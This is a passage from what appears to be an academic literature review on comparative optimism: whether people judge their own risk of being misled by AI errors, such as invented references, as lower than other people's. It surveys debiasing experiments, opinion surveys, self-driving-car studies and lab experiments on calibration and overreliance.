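The careless video closed the gap by making other people seem safer. Its viewers rated a friend's risk about one point lower than did the control group, who had watched nothing, and their own risk about a third of a point lower, which does not fit the idea that the video frightened them. The video about careful people lowered both ratings by about a point and a quarter. It left the gap as it was but made viewers feel considerably safer, which also counts against a strict version of the impersonal impact hypothesis. Only people who read the article about careful people rated their own risk higher, and in that experiment the overall level of the ratings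 did not differ reliably between the groups.

The statistical objection to comparative ratings matters less in these experiments, since any artefact should affect randomly assigned groups alike. However, a change in the gap between people's risk estimates for themselves and for others is hard to interpret. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd argue that an intervention that changes only people's estimates for others may have little or no effect on their own behaviour, although they allow that people may also respond to their relative risk.

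### Information about risk factors

One of the earliest attempts to reduce the gap probably worked by changing people's estimates for others. In a 1983 study that Dolinski and colleagues describe, Weinstein asked participants to list the factors that affected their chances of an event and gave some of them lists that others had written. Those who received the lists became less optimistic. The usual explanation is egocentrism, meaning that people give themselves credit for what they do to stay safe and forget that others do the same. Reading someone else's list corrects that oversight but gives readers no reason to think their own risk is higher.

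Weinstein's later work with William Klein was less encouraging. In *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (2002), a chapter first published as an article in 1995, Weinstein and Klein presented information about risk factors in several ways, but the bias persisted. In a few earlier studies by other researchers, telling people about their susceptibility increased preventive action. In others, it did not change their perception of the risk, or changed it too little to affect what they did.

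A likely reason for these failures is that readers can use a list of risk factors to argue that their own risk is either high or low. A man who learns that heart disease depends on smoking, diet, exercise and family history can usually find one factor on which he does well. Similarly, a user who reads that AI errors are more common with vague prompts, obscure subjects and old models can decide that her prompts are clear and that her risk is therefore low.

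Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues (2023), in *3–6-9 “Threatened-Me” Rule*, had more success by asking participants to produce the material themselves. In two online experiments with 1,330 people, some participants came up with pessimistic scenarios about COVID-19 infection and others with optimistic ones. The pessimistic scenarios removed the gap between people's estimates of their own risk and of others' risk in both experiments, and the optimistic scenarios made no difference. A scenario that someone has invented is probably harder to dismiss as another person's problem than a list of risk factors. The name "Threatened-Me" suggests that the researchers wanted to raise people's estimates of their own risk, but the gap can also close because the estimate for others falls, as happened with the videos.

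### Telling people the true rate

*Comparative Optimism and Perceptions of Specific Online Risks* (Betts, Abell and Buglass, 2023) tested whether telling people how common a risk is changes their estimates of it. In the second study, 158 people aged 18 to 25 in the United Kingdom estimated the percentage chance that they, and several other groups, would experience each of four online risks. They then saw how common the risk was in a Microsoft survey of British internet users, and estimated again.

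| Online risk | Survey rate (%) | Self, before and after | People the same age, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger seeking personal information | 48 | 59.8, 54.3 | 62.1, 53.7 |
| Phishing | 42 | 52.9, 47.2 | 53.6, 49.3 |
| Offensive nicknames | 54 | 47.8, 48.2 | 55.1, 53.7 |
| Unwanted sexual messages or images | 59 | 51.2, 52.2 | 62.4, 60.0 |

For the top two risks, participants had guessed too high, so the survey rate was good news. They lowered their ratings for both themselves and people their age, and their ratings for themselves moved about halfway to the survey rate. For the other two risks, they had rated their own risk below the survey rate. They raised those ratings by about one percentage point or less, closing 6% of the gap to the survey rate for nicknames and 13% for sexual messages.

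The pattern resembles the optimistic updating that Sharot and colleagues reported, but the study cannot establish that participants updated optimistically. All of them saw the survey rates, so some of the change might have occurred even without the rates, just from answering twice. The survey also covered teenagers and adults up to age 74, while most of the participants were women of about 20. A participant who knew that her life online differed from the national average had good reason not to move her estimate all the way to it.

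The study does show that accurate information can lower people's sense of risk, as the correct figure for lung cancer might do for smokers. Whether publishing an AI system's error rate makes people more careful therefore depends on whether they had guessed too high or too low, and a researcher who reports only the average change will mix the two groups.

### Living through the event

Personal experience seems to affect people's view of their own risk more directly. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concluded that past experience of a misfortune, a feeling of control over it, and knowing that feedback will come soon all affect mainly people's estimates of their own risk.

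*Recent Personal and Vicarious Experience With COVID-19* followed about 5,000 people in Belgium through five surveys between December 2020 and May 2021. Participants reported whether they or people they knew had had the disease, and how likely they thought they and the average peer were to catch it and to become seriously ill. Experience with the disease changed how optimistic participants were about their own risk, but not how they compared it with their peers' risk. Their estimates for the average peer must therefore have moved in the same direction and by roughly the same amount as their estimates for themselves.

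The video of careless people had the opposite effect, closing the gap without making anybody feel more at risk. For AI errors, the Belgian pattern would be more useful. A user who has been fooled by an invented reference may decide that everyone, including her, is more likely to miss one than she had thought. The gap between how she sees her own risk and other people's would be as wide as before, but she would have a new reason to look up the next reference.

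### Whether a corrected belief changes conduct

An intention is what someone expects or promises to do, such as checking every reference from now on. Behaviour is what they actually do, which a researcher has to observe or find in records.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns intentions rather than behavior. In studies that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite, researchers led participants to believe they were more likely than average to cause a car accident. These participants were more willing to say they would wear seat belts, drive more slowly on the freeway and use public transport. Dolinski and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to real consequences, in which students who were unrealistically optimistic about alcohol problems had more such problems over the next 18 months. But the researchers did not alter the students' optimism, so some other difference between the students,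 such as how much they drank, could explain both the optimism and the problems.

*Do unbiased people act more rationally?* (Izydorczak, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) found that people without unrealistic optimism about their risk of COVID-19 were less willing to be vaccinated, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism kept people from protecting themselves. The study combined six surveys from the summer of 2020, with 2,409 participants in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States, and grouped people by how they rated their own risk of infection against other people's. Participants also rated from 1 to 11 how likely they were to take a vaccine once one became available.

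| Group | Rating of own risk | Share of participants | Mean vaccine intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative optimists | Lower than others' | 51.9% | 6.98 |
| Comparative realists | Same as others' | 33.3% | 6.36 |
| Comparative pessimists | Higher than others' | 14.7% | 7.38 |

The realists were the least willing of the three groups to get vaccinated. The difference from the optimists was small, since a randomly chosen optimist would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen realist about 54% of the time. But it appeared again in two follow-up studies in 2021, with 1,404 and 1,508 participants. The realists had not rushed through the survey more than the others, and the groups' average risk estimates did not differ reliably. A weaker sense of control over their lives didn't explain the difference either. The reasons people gave were the best clue to the cause. Realists mentioned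 side effects and the speed of the vaccine's development more often, and in the last study their views on how the vaccine's dangers compared with the disease's were closer to the middle. Some optimists may also have underestimated their risk of side effects.

Izydorczak and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs, so their results don't show that removing someone's optimism would make her less willing to be vaccinated. They also counted people as "realists" if they gave themselves and others the same risk rating. A nurse on a COVID-19 ward who did this would be counted as a realist even though her own risk was much higher. The six surveys could measure only intention to be vaccinated, because no vaccine was available in the participants' countries at the time, and the two follow-up studies also asked only about intention.

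The finding still weakens the assumption that people without the bias will be more careful, because their decision also depends on what they think of the precaution. Looking up a reference has no side effects, so AI users may not share the realists' reluctance. But checking takes time, and a user who accepts that she may miss an invented reference can still decide that a minute per reference is too long.

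### Making a distant risk feel close

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people imagine a danger in their own lives. A participant answers questions about her circumstances, and a language model uses her answers to begin a story in which some event affects her. Other parts of the system predict the consequences for her and arrange them into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggests short continuations that she can accept or ignore.

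The researchers ran two randomised experiments on American policy questions. One had 1,007 participants, and those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training funds. The other had 894, and those using the system wrote about a day on which a cyberattack disabled satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. All participants then rated how easily they could imagine the effects on their own lives and how relevant the issue felt, which the researchers call psychological closeness. They also answered policy questions. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

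| Comparison | Closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote her own story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on closeness was nearly the same for both topics, but the effect on attitudes was much larger for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's opinions about science funding were already more settled.

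The experiments measured feelings and opinions, which participants reported straight after the task, rather than behaviour. The closest they came to measuring action was asking whether participants would vote against cuts to satellite security or oppose a politician who proposed them. Participants did not rate anyone else's risk, so the results cannot show whether they saw their own risk differently from other people's. Closeness is also different from probability, since a person can picture a satellite failure in detail and still think it unlikely. The researchers point out that the system could also make an invented danger feel relevant.

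Their method nevertheless suggests how a message might overcome the impersonal impact that Tyler and Cook described. Many participants said it worked because it connected an abstract issue to their own lives. Others discovered that they relied on satellites in ways they had never thought about, such as when paying by card. In a comparable exercise based on her own literature review, the student would write about the afternoon when her supervisor looks up the fourth reference on her list and cannot find it. This would probably help her less than it would help someone who had never heard of invented references. In the funding experiment, the method's advantage over the expert's story was 0.55 among people who knew little about the subject and 0.16 among the rest.

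The details would have to be believable. Some participants rejected the 14-month wait as exaggerated, and others found the satellite attack too apocalyptic. A story about one missing reference and an awkward meeting might therefore persuade the student more than one in which she loses her degree. Even a believable story could make her distrust correct references along with false ones, so a test would have to give her both kinds and record which she looked up.

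She would also need to know what to do. About one in six of the classifiable complaints about the satellite stories was that the story described the disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. She can usually catch an invented reference by searching for its title. It is much harder to find the one false sentence in a chatbot's summary of a 200-page report without reading the report. Weinstein and Klein note that underestimating a risk can spare people anxiety when they can do little about it. A vivid story about an error in such a summary might therefore make her more anxious without making her any better at finding one.

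## Surveys that compare AI risks to oneself and to others

Surveys have asked people how much AI will harm them and others, how much it will change their work, how well they use it, and how easily its false messages would fool them. Most of these surveys found a self-other gap, although some gaps were very small and one survey found a gap in the opposite direction. Almost none of the questions were about wrong answers people get when they use AI themselves, so the results are only indirectly relevant to the student and her references.

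### Harm from AI in general

SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* (roughly, "It isn't me that AI will replace") reports an online survey of a representative sample of 1,029 Polish adults, conducted in September and October 2025. Respondents rated how likely the development of AI was to harm people's working or private lives in the coming months or years, from 0 ("completely impossible") to 100 ("quite certain"). They gave separate ratings for themselves or those closest to them, the average person in their city, the average citizen of their country, and the average person in the world.

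Perceived risk rose with social distance. Respondents rated the risk to the average person in their city 1.2 points higher than the risk to themselves and their circle. The gap was 2.4 points for the average citizen and 3.7 points for the average person in the world. These gaps are statistically reliable but small. Women's ratings were 4.9 points higher than men's overall, a larger difference than any of these gaps. Age, education and employment did not reliably change the pattern.

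The wording may have narrowed the gap, because the first question covered family and friends as well as the respondent. If a respondent and four people close to her each have an independent 10% risk of harm from AI, the chance that at least one of them will be harmed is 41%. An accurate answer to the first question would then be about four times her own risk. Few respondents probably calculated this, but anyone who thought of a worried brother or an unemployed friend may have given a higher number.

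The survey meets the first of the three conditions, a self-other gap, but for harm in general rather than for AI errors. SWPS University calls the pattern unrealistic optimism, although the survey did not measure anyone's true risk. In Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, the psychologist Paweł Muniak, who wrote the report, suggests that people who expect AI to harm mainly others may see no need to act immediately. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure behaviour, so testing it would take another survey.

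### Jobs and skills

*Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, proposes the term "comparative AI optimism" for the belief that AI threatens one's own job or skills less than those of colleagues or peers. It describes two surveys, one of people in the music industry about losing work to AI and one of undergraduates about losing academic skills. It reports preliminary support for the hypothesis that people hold this belief, but it gives no figures, and data collection was still under way. If the result holds for skills, it would also matter for AI errors, because a student who thinks chatbots are making her classmates, but not her, worse at judging sources may be slow to notice that she has stopped checking the chatbots' answers.

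The gap is much larger in American data on jobs. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, reanalysed a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022. Among about 5,100 employed adults, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves.

Ford argues that this difference does not establish a bias, because nobody yet knows the workers' true risks. Jobs differ, so a roofer could be right to expect that AI will change the economy but leave roofing much as it is. Ford regresses workers' views of their own risk on their views of the general risk and calls the slope the translation rate. A slope of 1 would mean that concern about workers in general carries over fully into concern about oneself. But differences between jobs can pull the slope below 1 even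 if every worker judges her own risk accurately, so the slope Ford found, about 0.45, could come from accurate workers or from optimistic ones.

The wording of the questions further weakens the case for bias. Transforming four jobs in ten would be a major impact on workers generally, so the 71% and the 40% could all be right. A major impact could also be good, although Ford treats the answers as a measure of concern.

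The Polish survey is less open to Ford's objection because it asked about the average citizen and used the same scale for both ratings. As in the survey by Fischhoff and colleagues, accurate ratings from a representative sample should have shown no gap on average. The 2.4-point gap therefore suggests a small error in the ratings, perhaps only an overestimate of the risk to others.

Ford also tested whether the gap depends on experience with AI. Heavy users might reassure themselves by thinking of what AI cannot do, which would widen the gap, or they might find it easier to imagine AI doing their own work, which would narrow it. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 49% of light users and 59% of heavy users expected one on themselves. Among the other workers, about 9% of both light and heavy users expected a major impact on themselves. Ford concludes that using AI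 makes the personal stakes more vivid, but acknowledges that heavy users may have more exposed jobs, or may use AI because they already expect it to change their work. Pew ran the survey about two weeks after ChatGPT was released, so most of these heavy users would have had little experience with chatbots.

### Being a better user than other people

In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best survey evidence that many people trust their own skill with a chatbot more than other people's. They asked a national sample of 1,004 Americans to rate themselves and others on how capable they were of using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently, and on how much they would benefit from it. Respondents tended to rate themselves higher on both.

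The gap in perceived capability depended on how much respondents felt they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew. If real expertise produced the gap, it should have been wider among people who actually knew more. This is some evidence for the second condition, that the gap is unwarranted, but it is indirect, because a person could know little about how ChatGPT works and still look up every reference it gives her.

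The survey did not test the third condition, whether the gap leads people to accept wrong answers, because it measured opinions on policy instead of reliance. People with a wider gap in perceived capability were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support programmes that teach people to use it. They may have thought that other users needed lessons but that they themselves did not need protection.

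Researchers seem to view their colleagues in a similar way. In *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a large survey of researchers, respondents trusted their own judgement when they used language models for limited, low-risk tasks, but worried about more extensive or inappropriate use by others. Some of them were probably right, since a researcher who uses a chatbot only to polish her sentences faces a smaller risk of invented references than one who has it write a literature review. But they can't all face less risk than their colleagues, because most of them are also colleagues of other researchers.

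People may also underestimate how much others use AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% of an American sample had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks, yet respondents guessed on average that only about 42% of the population had ever done so. Their guesses were even lower for their friends, relatives and close colleagues. Someone who underestimates other people's use of AI should, all else being equal, expect them to encounter fewer AI errors than she does. This would work against a self-other gap, so a survey on AI errors would need to ask about risk per answer as well as risk per year.

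### Being taken in by AI-made content

Communication researchers have looked for the third-person effect in reactions to AI-made content, usually by asking respondents how much a message would influence them and how much it would influence others. These questions are closer to the topic of AI errors than questions about jobs are. But they concern false material that other people spread, and people may be less wary of an answer they requested from a chatbot than of a rumour on social media.

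The main evidence against a self-other gap comes from Fu and Li's *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026), an analysis of 726 questionnaires on AI-generated misinformation. Respondents recognised that such misinformation could easily influence them too. This counts against the idea that people generally see themselves as immune, but it doesn't exclude a small gap, because people can think of themselves as vulnerable and still think others slightly more so. Respondents who perceived stronger effects, whether on themselves or on others, also reported more corrective action against misinformation, but not more restrictive action.

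People may show such modesty partly because they find AI-made content hard to judge. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, showed 497 people in Taiwan a false health message in the style of the messaging app LINE. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages, and others came from rumours that fact-checkers had debunked. Participants rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public. The gap between the two ratings was smaller among those who found the message more effortful to judge (a standardised coefficient of −0.30). It was larger among people who rated themselves higher on AI literacy (0.22) or on their ability to verify information (0.24).

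Participants then tried to tell AI-written messages from human ones and got 53.2% right, barely better than guessing. This result does not establish that people with a large gap were fooling themselves. Every message was false, whoever had written it, so a reader might wrongly attribute one to a person and still know that lemon water does not prevent cancer.

Chen and Chiu's results on behaviour also run against the third condition. People with a wider self-other gap were less willing to forward the message unchanged and more willing to forward it with a warning. Someone who thinks a rumour will fool her relatives has good reason not to send it to them. The study measured intentions, and forwarding a message is different from believing it, but the finding suggests that a self-other gap can go with more careful conduct. In a second stage with 378 participants, short lessons on AI and misinformation,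 especially one on emotional manipulation, reduced the gap and improved accuracy. The lessons could have improved accuracy directly, so the experiment does not show that narrowing the gap helped.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, came closest to testing whether people's view of themselves is warranted. In November 2025 they recruited 973 American adults to classify 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. Before starting, participants guessed how many videos they would classify correctly. They also imagined 100 American adults lined up by their skill at spotting AI-generated videos and said where they would stand.

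On average, participants placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile. Their true ranks within the study had to average 50, so they placed themselves 12.8 points too high. But as a group they judged their own ability well, predicting that they would get 62% of the videos right and getting 62.5%. They seem instead to have underestimated everyone else's ability, which fits the pattern that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd described for health risks.

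The figure of 12.8 may be too high, because the question was about American adults but Xue and colleagues ranked participants only against one another. People who take part in online studies may spot AI videos better than most Americans do. Still, the survey meets the first two conditions better than any other here, though it measured skill at spotting AI videos rather than errors in a chatbot's answers.

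Participants also rated how sure they were about each video and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. Overconfidence about particular videos was consistently associated with a greater willingness to share and a tendency to judge videos human-made. The evidence was less consistent for overrating oneself relative to others. If the same holds for chatbots, users' certainty about a particular answer may affect their behavior more than how they think they compare with other users.

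Older people, frequent users of AI tools and those who considered themselves skilled at recognising AI content were more likely to place themselves too high. Ford, by contrast, found that heavy users were more concerned about themselves, but the two results are compatible because people who use AI every day may become both more worried about their jobs and more confident that they can spot its output.

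### Self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars builds on the better-than-average effect that Svenson and others found among drivers. It asks people how they compare with others and what they would let a machine do for them. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, points out that carmakers and regulators often aim for a car that is safer than the average human driver. People who think they already drive more safely than average may see little benefit in such a car. In his online survey of American drivers, most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow it on public roads.

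Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. This scale did not let people rate themselves worse than average, so the second study asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so at least half placed themselves in roughly the safest quarter of drivers, more than could correctly belong there.

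In both studies, people who rated their own driving higher demanded more safety from a self-driving car. Only 11% of respondents in the first study would ride in one that avoided 10% of the accidents that average drivers have. This reluctance could lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing such cars early, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

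The third study tested whether the inflated self-ratings cause the demand for safety. Half of the 1,925 participants read that most people wrongly think they are better than average, with driving among the examples. Everyone then rated their own driving and said how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be, driven by either a human or a computer. The text lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they demanded from a human driver, but did not reliably change the safety they demanded from a self-driving car.

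This is the only study here that changed people's view of themselves and then asked what they would entrust to a machine. Participants became more modest, but no more willing to accept the machine. The question was hypothetical, and a stronger message might have made them more willing. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that because self-regard and reliance are correlated, changing one will change the other.

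Distrust of the machine may explain some of the demand for safer self-driving cars. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports four studies in China and South Korea, where participants wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. When the researchers described two cars with equal safety records, participants accepted less risk from the self-driving one because they trusted it less. This difference can arise even in people who don't think highly of their own driving.

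*Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) compared how much vehicle automation people want for themselves and for others. According to *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, half of a representative sample of 579 Americans chose a level of automation for themselves and the other half chose one for others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average choice for oneself was level 2, at which the car can steer and control its speed but the driver can intervene at any time. The average choice for others was level 3, at which the car also monitors the road. In a second experiment, with 803 people, preference for a fully automated car was 40 out of 100 for oneself and 52 for others.

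Agarwal and colleagues found that people's higher opinion of their own driving explained this difference, while their opinion of the cars did not. This supports the idea that people can agree on how well a machine performs but differ in how much they want to rely on it. But a driver also has a selfish reason to want other people's cars automated, since other drivers' mistakes could injure her.

### Why the same self-regard can lower or raise reliance

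Confidence in one's own abilities seems to predict opposite responses to self-driving cars and chatbots. People who think highly of their own driving are reluctant to hand it over, but the worry about chatbots is that people who think highly of their own judgement will accept too much. The difference is that people use their driving skill to do the task themselves, whereas they use their judgement to check the chatbot's answers.

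When people can use either their own skill or a machine, they choose whichever seems better, so overrating themselves leads to underreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which, among 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that participants who thought they were better than the AI at judging whether others were lying departed further from its predictions (a correlation of 0.34).

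With a chatbot, the user's skill is often the safeguard instead. The student asks for a reference, reads it quickly and decides whether to look it up, rather than choosing between it and one she remembers. Here, overrating herself can lead to overreliance. Suppose again that the chatbot invents 20 references in 100, and that a quick reading catches half of them without raising doubts about any real ones. She is left with 90 references, 10 of them false. If looking one up takes a minute, she will find a false reference for every nine minutes of work. But if she believes that her quick reading catches nine in ten, she thinks she has 82 references left, 2 of them false. She would then expect to find one for every 41 minutes of work, and might reasonably decide not to look them up.

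This is a prediction, not a finding. Confidence could also make people check more, because someone who expects to catch errors has more reason to look for them. The effect probably depends on whether people overestimate how well they can catch errors at a glance or with a careful check.

The drivers in Agarwal and colleagues' first experiment wanted less automation for themselves than for others, but at level 2 a driver must keep watching the road and correct the car's mistakes. A driver who refuses a fully automated car because she thinks highly of her own driving might, for the same reason, be too relaxed about supervising a partly automated one.

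### The survey that is missing

No study appears to have both asked people how likely they and the average user are to be misled by an AI error and measured how often those people follow wrong answers. The closest studies each cover part of this.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people how confident they were that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI. 95.4% were at least somewhat confident, though more than half of them chose only "moderately" or "somewhat". Learners in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) did not express a strong sense that they relied too much on language models. Neither result includes a rating for other users.

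*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) measured overreliance. Students who said after the task that they had relied on the chatbot too much tended to have done so (a correlation of 0.36), which suggests some self-awareness. Neither their trust in AI nor their AI literacy before the task was reliably related to overreliance. Beliefs reported beforehand may therefore be poor predictors of which wrong answers people accept, and the same might be true of a gap between the AI risks people see for themselves and for others.

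| Study | What people rated | Rating for others? | Standard for judging the ratings | Measure of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Capability in using ChatGPT | Yes | Actual knowledge of ChatGPT | None |
| Chen and Chiu | Influence of a false health message | Yes | Telling AI from human authors | Intention to forward |
| Xue and colleagues | Skill at spotting AI videos | Yes | Score on 18 videos | Intention to share |
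| *When Should I Trust This?* | Ability to evaluate AI accuracy | No | None | None |
| *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* | Their own overreliance | No | Measured overreliance | Wrong AI advice followed |

The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell students that 20 of a chatbot's next 100 references are false, then ask how many of the 20 they would accept and how many the average participant would. The students would then work through the list, free to look up whatever they liked. Giving everyone the error rate would separate optimism about oneself from ignorance about the chatbot, and comparing each student's prediction with the number of false references they accepted would show whose optimism was unwarranted. To test whether the gap between the two predictions causes overreliance, the researchers would also have to change that gap in a random half of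 the students before they started the list, then count both the true and the false references each group rejected.

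## Experiments on how well people judge AI answers and their own use of AI

Laboratory studies have measured three misjudgements that could each lead users to accept a wrong answer: overestimating how often the AI is right, overestimating how well they catch its errors, and underestimating how much they rely on it. The last two could be optimism about themselves, but only a study that also asks about other users can show whether people rate themselves more favourably than they rate others.

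### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own probabilities, which chatbot users don't normally see. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers defined the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they had the model judge whether its own short answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true".

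The 301 participants each read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers could check both kinds of confidence against the correct answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the error is 30 percentage points. People's average error was much larger than the models' for every model and type of question. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because participants were too confident.

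The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the models' scores and people's.

| Model and questions | Answers right | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
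| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but participants could recover little of it from the explanations.

The calibration gap may partly result from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the sets included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Someone who knew roughly how accurate a chatbot usually is could have overestimated its accuracy on such a set. This is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, because people's confidence and the models' confidence were compared on the same answers. All three models are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

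Participants seem to have overestimated the AI without overestimating themselves. Their median estimate of how well they would do on similar multiple-choice questions ranged from 30% to 45% across topics. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge had scored 35% on such questions. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not reliably better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 percentage points, the same as everyone else's. Steyvers and colleagues did not ask how well other people would judge the answers, so their results show a general overestimate of AI but do not measure the self-other gap.

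### Expecting errors in the wrong places

People may struggle to tell right AI answers from wrong ones because they judge AI as they would judge a person. If a colleague cannot add two fractions, it is reasonable to doubt that she can solve a harder problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the habit of applying this reasoning to AI "human projection". They tested it with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

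Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to find the same problems hard as people do. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 percentage points, participants' estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by about 3 points. In a comparison group that estimated a randomly chosen person's chance instead, the estimate fell by 6.5 points. After learning how ChatGPT had done on another problem, participants lost more confidence in it if it had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one, and gained more if it had solved a hard problem than if it had solved an easy one.

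This reasoning can lead people to use AI for the wrong tasks. In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a person or ChatGPT should do a problem, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of each. With ten problems of each kind, giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT would yield about 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using ChatGPT throughout. Yet after 60 trials, 34% of participants chose ChatGPT for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, and 15% did when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

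Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually accurate. All the answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less understandable mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the other parents.

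ChatGPT 3.5's results are now dated, but the habit can still mislead users wherever human difficulty is a poor guide to AI errors. A person with a paper in front of her can easily copy down its author, title and year, but would find it hard to summarise a scholarly debate. The student with the literature review may therefore check the chatbot's summary carefully but trust its references, which may be invented. She could make this mistake even if she believed that her chatbot invents as many references as everyone else's.

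### Estimating one's own score

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people how well they had done with an AI's help. The research, led from Aalto University in Finland, used 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the first study, 246 people worked on the problems with ChatGPT beside the questions and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. In the second, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and the researchers promised both groups extra pay for estimating their scores accurately.

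In the second study, participants with ChatGPT scored 13.3 on average and thought they had scored 17.1. Those without it scored 9.7 and thought they had scored 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by about four points. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by almost the same amount.

Fernandes and colleagues found a larger bias with AI in their first study, but their comparison group came from earlier research by others. The title of a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than this comparison supports. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that AI makes it harder to judge oneself because a novice can now produce work that looks like an expert's. That may be true, but people also overestimate themselves without AI. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 128 people predict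 strangers' incomes without AI and classified 90.6% of them as overconfident and 0.8% as underconfident.

The first Aalto study also asked participants to compare themselves with the others and to estimate how ChatGPT would have done alone.

| What participants estimated after the task | Mean estimate | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT, out of 20 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT's score alone, out of 20 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
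| Own score without ChatGPT, out of 20 | 11.6 | 9.5 (people in earlier research) |
| Share of participants they outperformed | 69% | About 50% |

Since the average participant cannot outperform 69% of the group, these ranks are evidence that participants as a group overrated their performance with AI relative to others. Their estimates before the test were almost as high, at 67%. But the ranks cover the whole test, so they don't measure how well participants thought they could catch ChatGPT's errors. Someone could think she was good at logic or at writing prompts without thinking she was good at spotting wrong answers.

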